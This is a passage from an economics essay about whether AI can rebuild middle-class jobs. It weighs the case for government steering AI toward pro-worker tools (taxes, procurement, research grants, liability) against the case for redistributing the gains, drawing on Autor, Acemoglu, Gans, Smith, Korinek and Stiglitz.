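Autor sees AI's ability to spread expertise as a reason for hope. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argues that with AI's guidance, people with suitable training could make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other highly paid experts. He takes the nurse practitioner as a model. Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced degrees who can diagnose patients and prescribe treatment, which once only doctors could do.

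Autor presents the essay as a claim about what is possible if AI is used well, though many people have read it as a prediction. He does think it close to certain that aging rich countries will run short of workers before they run short of jobs. Whether AI rebuilds the middle class depends partly on policy. Nurse practitioners owe their position mainly to new training programs and changes in the rules about who may treat patients, and less to technology. Better AI wouldn't have been enough if the law had still required a doctor's signature.

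Access to good advice doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. Autor cites an experiment in which AI help did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them, because they didn't know when to trust it. He therefore expects people to need a foundation of expertise before AI can help them with harder work. The required training would also keep qualified workers fairly scarce, so they would earn more than if anyone could do the work.

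Giving nurses some of a doctor's work is expertise-leveling, which Autor, Acemoglu and Johnson rate as ambiguous in their 2026 paper. Autor's 2024 essay was more favorable because he applied a different standard. He asked whether more people could reach well-paid work, even if experts lost part of their advantage. In 2026, he and his coauthors reserved the label "unambiguously pro-worker" for technology that creates only winners, and cheaper competition from nurses could hurt doctors.

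Acemoglu and colleagues don't always apply that stricter standard. A Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that converts text to speech and back, so that couriers with hearing impairments could call customers. These couriers had received worse reviews than others, and the chatbot closed the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues class it as pro-worker, but by their own definition it is expertise-leveling, because other couriers were already making those calls. The other couriers may lose some of what these couriers gain, though few people would think that a good reason to withhold the chatbot.

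Gans sees the same problem with education. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass schooling destroyed their advantage. He doesn't recall anyone concluding that universal education was bad for workers. He also finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI, which requires a technology to expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. Expertise usually loses value as more people acquire it.

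The comparison is a good answer to anyone who would reject a tool because it exposes experts to competition, but it gives less reason to expect the newcomers' gains to last. People who learn to read keep the skill, while people who depend on a tool can be displaced when the tool improves. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that driverless taxis could displace ride-hailing drivers in this way.

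## Could government steer AI well, and would sharing the gains work better?

Economists usually justify intervening in a market by pointing to something its prices don't reflect. Governments restrict fossil fuels, for example, because the people who buy and sell them don't pay for the pollution. Gans doesn't think Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's 2026 paper clearly identifies an equivalent for AI.

Gans had already defended companies' choices in his 2023 review of *Power and Progress*. He expects companies to adopt AI only where the gains are large, because using it requires them to reorganize their work, which is difficult. GitHub's coding assistant, for instance, had raised programmers' productivity by as much as 50 percent. He also saw no evidence that managers took a short-term view of what workers contribute.

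But a company can gain from a machine without producing more. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that some workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere, often because the company depends on their know-how. Suppose a product leaves a surplus of $100 after all costs, including what its workers could earn in other jobs, and the workers can bargain for half of it. A machine that makes them replaceable but cuts the surplus to $80 is still worth buying, because the owners keep all $80 instead of $50.

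Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. A 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, finds the same incentive in a theoretical model, where companies choose less efficient technologies if these make workers easier to replace. So Gans may be right that companies adopt AI where they expect large gains, but some of those gains can come out of workers' pay. The $20 that disappears in the example is a loss to society that the owners have no reason to prevent.

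### How taxes favor machines

The tax code gives companies another reason to automate. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the United States taxes labor too heavily and capital too lightly. Brown reports that they estimate an average tax of 25 percent on labor over several decades, while the tax on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15 percent in the 1990s to 5 percent in the 2000s and 2010s.

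Suppose a worker can do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110. If a 25% tax on labor and a 5% tax on machines are added to those costs, the company pays $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the machine. It buys the machine, even though the machine uses more resources. If the tax rates were equal, it would hire the worker.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that ideal tax rates would raise employment by about 4 percent but the labor share by only 0.78 percentage points. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the labor share has fallen six points since 1981, so tax reform could create many jobs but reverse only about an eighth of that fall.

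Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* argues particularly for reducing bonus depreciation, which lets businesses deduct much of the cost of an investment immediately. In 2025 Congress instead made full bonus depreciation permanent.

Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that critics of machines such as self-checkout kiosks ignore what cashiers could do in other jobs. A government that shares this worry could still even out the tax rates on labor and machines by cutting taxes on labor, which Korinek and Stiglitz call one of the most natural ways to steer technology.

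Acemoglu and colleagues also blame AI developers. The leading companies have built their businesses around selling automation software, and start-ups often hope to sell to those companies or build on their platforms. The field has aimed from the start to build machines that outthink people. This argument is weaker, because a developer that ignored a profitable market for pro-worker tools would leave it to a competitor. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the market might correct itself in time, and that pro-worker tools might be less profitable. They have no authoritative estimate of how much AI investment goes into automation.

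### Which policies depend on prediction?

Gans describes the paper's nine policy directions as a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies" with no obvious connection to any bias in the market. The list is easier to judge by asking which policies require an official to decide whether a technology helps workers.

| Policy direction | What the government would do | Must an official judge the technology? |
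|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Set goals for AI and buy tools that meet them | Yes |
| Research grants | Fund AI designed to work well with people | Yes |
| Competition for excellence | Offer prizes instead of buying to a fixed specification | Yes |
| AI expertise in government | Hire specialists to advise agencies | Only if agencies use the advice to choose tools |
| Taxes | Tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software | No |
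| Antitrust | Stop dominant AI companies from shutting out rivals | No |
| Worker voice | Give workers a say in how AI is developed and used | No |
| Protection of expertise | Give people more control over work that companies use to train AI | No |
| Licensing | Let more workers do tasks now reserved for licensed experts | No |

The objection that nobody can predict a technology's effects applies to the first three. Smith warned in 2023, in *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers is a bad idea*, that a panel choosing which AI research to encourage would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

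Even supporters of steering might disagree on such a panel about how to classify a tool. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek's examples of labor-friendly AI include augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical aircraft maintenance tool, the Automator, that does much the same thing, but they classify it as pure automation.

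Another problem with prizes is that they, like patents, may leave society worse off than no policy at all. The economists Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus agree that markets misdirect research, because companies race toward easy projects and don't capture the full value of what they invent. But in an abstract published by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), they conclude that a policy can't fully correct this unless it accounts for inventions that nobody has made.

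The objection applies less to research grants. Acemoglu and colleagues want the government to fund research into why some teams of people and AI make better decisions than either would alone, while others do worse. Researchers can study this in experiments without forecasting wages. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues think that is enough to make a difference, though it is far less than AI companies spend.

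Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is "challenging to target human-complementary work in the abstract", so they propose that government concentrate on health care and education, where it is already the main customer. Public insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers 92 percent of spending on schools. For example, Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI's help.

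As a large customer, government can set conditions for how hospitals use an AI tool and withdraw its money if the results are bad, so it doesn't have to get everything right in advance. But governments want to spend less on health care and schools, and wages make up much of the cost. An agency that buys an AI assistant for teachers could later use it to justify larger classes.

The other policies don't require predictions, but most of them give less control over the result. Stronger competition might produce better tools for nurses, or cheaper ways to replace call-center workers. Looser licensing encourages expertise-leveling, whose effect on workers Acemoglu and colleagues themselves rate as ambiguous. Equal tax treatment has the best justification, because it removes a known distortion whether or not anyone can tell which machines are good for workers.

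### What governments have managed to steer

Governments have often shaped technology, though rarely with workers in mind. *AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that the federal government was pivotal to the early internet, GPS and mRNA vaccines, but adds that officials who award research grants don't ask how an invention will affect the demand for labor. GPS began as a military navigation system, and decades later it helped ride-hailing drivers compete with taxi drivers who had memorized the streets.

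Governments have had more success when they could identify a specific harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes how regulators forced companies to replace leaded gasoline and the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Regulation encouraged both research into the alternatives and their adoption.

He also describes a government choice that turned out badly. Early heavy-water nuclear reactors cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the government chose light-water reactors for nuclear submarines, which led private companies to develop the same design for power stations, and other designs fell behind.

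Acemoglu and colleagues' main example of successful steering is electronic health records. In 2009 about 10 percent of American hospitals had them. Congress then introduced financial rewards and penalties, and in less than a decade almost every hospital had adopted the records. The program shows that a government can get a technology into nearly every hospital. But we can't tell from adoption figures whether the records made doctors' and nurses' expertise more valuable, which is the goal of steering, or mainly gave them more typing to do.

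Clean energy is a common model for steering AI, but economists disagree about how much government help clean energy needs. In *Transition to Green Technology along the Supply Chain*, Aghion, Barrage and colleagues (2025) modeled hydrogen use in trucking, aviation and other heavy transport. They found that without industrial policy, the economy can get stuck with far too much pollution even if the government taxes carbon. They also found that subsidizing the wrong part of the supply chain could derail the transition. In *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, Donald (2025) found that clean technologies can catch up by building on knowledge from dirty ones, which makes a "big push" from government unnecessary.

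Both models concern a problem that scientists can measure in tons of carbon dioxide. No comparable unit exists for how much a new AI tool will hurt workers, and Acemoglu and Johnson admit in *Power and Progress* that the effects of digital technologies are "much harder" to determine.

None of these programs pushed a company to choose one invention over another for workers' sake, so they don't answer Smith's complaint that *Power and Progress* contains no such case. In his Noahpinion review, he notes that the American unions the book praises demanded training to operate new machines in the 1960s, rather than asking for different machines.

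### The telephone operators

EIG's best historical example is the telephone operator, once one of the most common jobs for American women. AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches, and the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to the women who had held those jobs. Many operators lost their jobs. Years later they were less likely to be working, and those who had found other jobs tended to be in lower-paying occupations. Young women who entered the labor market afterwards did not suffer lasting harm, because other employers hired them at wages that were not significantly lower.

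EIG calls the replacement of telephone operators by mechanical switches one of the largest "so-so" automation shocks in history, but is glad the government didn't stop it, because those switches led to the digital ones behind modern telecommunications. An official who judged the mechanical switches by their immediate effect on operators might have held back a much more valuable technology. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers instead of steering innovation.

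The example is a good argument against banning a machine, but Acemoglu and colleagues don't propose banning any. The jobs that younger women found didn't help the operators, who did badly, so the example also doesn't show that the market worked out well for everyone.

EIG also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A few large companies dominate AI and know much more about it than regulators do. A goal as vague as "help workers" would make it easier for these companies to write rules that keep smaller rivals out. The risk is serious for procurement and prizes, where a company can win money by describing its product as pro-worker, and smaller for equal tax rates, which don't depend on how a company describes its product.

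In July 2026 many economists signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", that called for steering AI to complement people. Acemoglu helped revise it before signing. Smith declined to sign because it didn't specify any policies or who would do the steering. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, which the economist Brad DeLong republished with comments, Smith wrote that Acemoglu wanted "to put him and his friends in charge of AI development".

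Acemoglu argued in October 2026 that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction and that relying too much on technocrats could be dangerous. Voters can decide how much they are willing to give up to protect jobs, but they can't predict a tool's effects any better than experts can, and someone still has to work out which policies would protect those jobs.

### Before or after the harm?

Acemoglu made that argument in questions he posted on Twitter, and Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) describes Acemoglu's approach to AI agents that misbehave as "walls on use", which would confine AI to safe areas. Gans replies that walls would prevent people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people. The exchange was about security, but the same disagreement applies to jobs.

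Gans sets out his reasoning in a 2024 model of two competing technologies, where nobody knows whether either is harmful. The chance of discovering a harm depends on how much of the economy uses the technology. Suppose a technology has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. If half the economy uses it and no harm appears, the chance falls to 25 percent. Under a ban, the chance stays at 40 percent because nobody uses the technology and the regulator learns nothing about it. Gans finds that making companies liable for any harm they cause often works better than restricting a technology in advance.

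The result assumes that companies can switch technologies freely once they discover a harm, and that people learn about harms only by using the technology. These assumptions may not hold for jobs. Acemoglu and his coauthor Todd Lensman have argued that a technology can be hard to scale back once companies depend on it, and they assume that people can learn about its harms without using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* notes that Gans's case for learning from experience is weaker if adoption is irreversible. Even if AT&T had returned to manual switchboards ten years after automating them, its former operators would still have lost ten years of their careers.

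Liability also requires an identifiable defendant. A town can trace lead pollution to a factory, but a translator whose pay falls because thousands of companies use AI can't say which of them caused the loss. Responses to lost jobs or pay therefore usually rely on taxes and benefits instead of lawsuits.

### Sharing the gains

Smith prefers policies that raise workers' share of income no matter which technologies companies choose. He suggests wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income, industry-wide union bargaining (sectoral bargaining), and seats for workers on company boards (co-determination). He also proposes near-universal cash benefits and a tax on profits that would rise automatically if workers' share of income fell too low. The government could set such a rule without predicting anything, but it would first have to decide how to measure that share, which economists still dispute.

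The wage subsidy would also do some steering. In the earlier example, a worker cost $125 after tax and a machine $115.50. A $10 subsidy would lower the worker's cost to $115, so the company would hire the worker. Smith acknowledges this and argues that if entrepreneurs have any idea what effect their inventions will have, a subsidy would encourage them to invent tools that complement workers. His position here is close to that of Acemoglu and colleagues, who want to change the relative cost of workers and machines through the tax code.

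Stronger unions could have mixed effects. Smith observes that German unions, which have seats on company boards, tend to support automation, while American dockworkers fight it. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it. Giving workers more power could therefore speed up the replacement of some of them unless it also improves relations with their employers.

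In their 2021 draft, Korinek and Stiglitz explain when to steer and when to redistribute by considering two extreme cases, with real governments somewhere in between. A planner who can move money between people at no cost should choose whichever technology produces the most and then share out the proceeds. A planner who can't transfer money at all can help workers only by choosing technologies that raise their pay, even if total output is lower.

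Suppose technology X produces $100, of which workers and owners get $50 each. Technology Y produces only $95, but workers get $60 and owners $35. If no money is lost in transfers, X is better, because the government can take $10 from the owners and give it to the workers, leaving workers with $60 and owners with $40. But if 40 cents of every dollar collected is lost to administration and weaker incentives, the government must take almost $17 from the owners to give the workers $10. The owners end up with about $33, less than the $35 they would get with Y. The workers have $60 either way, so Y is better. In this example, steering toward Y is better than transfers when more than a third of the money collected is lost.

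Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that steering at first becomes more useful as technology makes labor less valuable. Past a certain point, however, its benefits shrink and redistribution becomes the better policy. For example, if wages were only 2 percent of national income, doubling every wage would help workers less than giving them 3 percent of national income in cash.

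Korinek therefore recommends both steering AI and sharing the gains. Steering now would allow time to build new institutions, such as a basic income that grows as the share of income from work falls. He and Stiglitz doubt that governments could sustain transfers large enough to support much of the workforce, and they value jobs for identity and meaning as well as pay.

However, the planner in their model knows how each technology will affect wages. If an official chose Y and it did nothing for workers' pay, the economy would lose $5 of output and the government would still have to redistribute. A cash transfer doesn't depend on such a forecast, so redistribution is safer than steering when the two seem to cost about the same.
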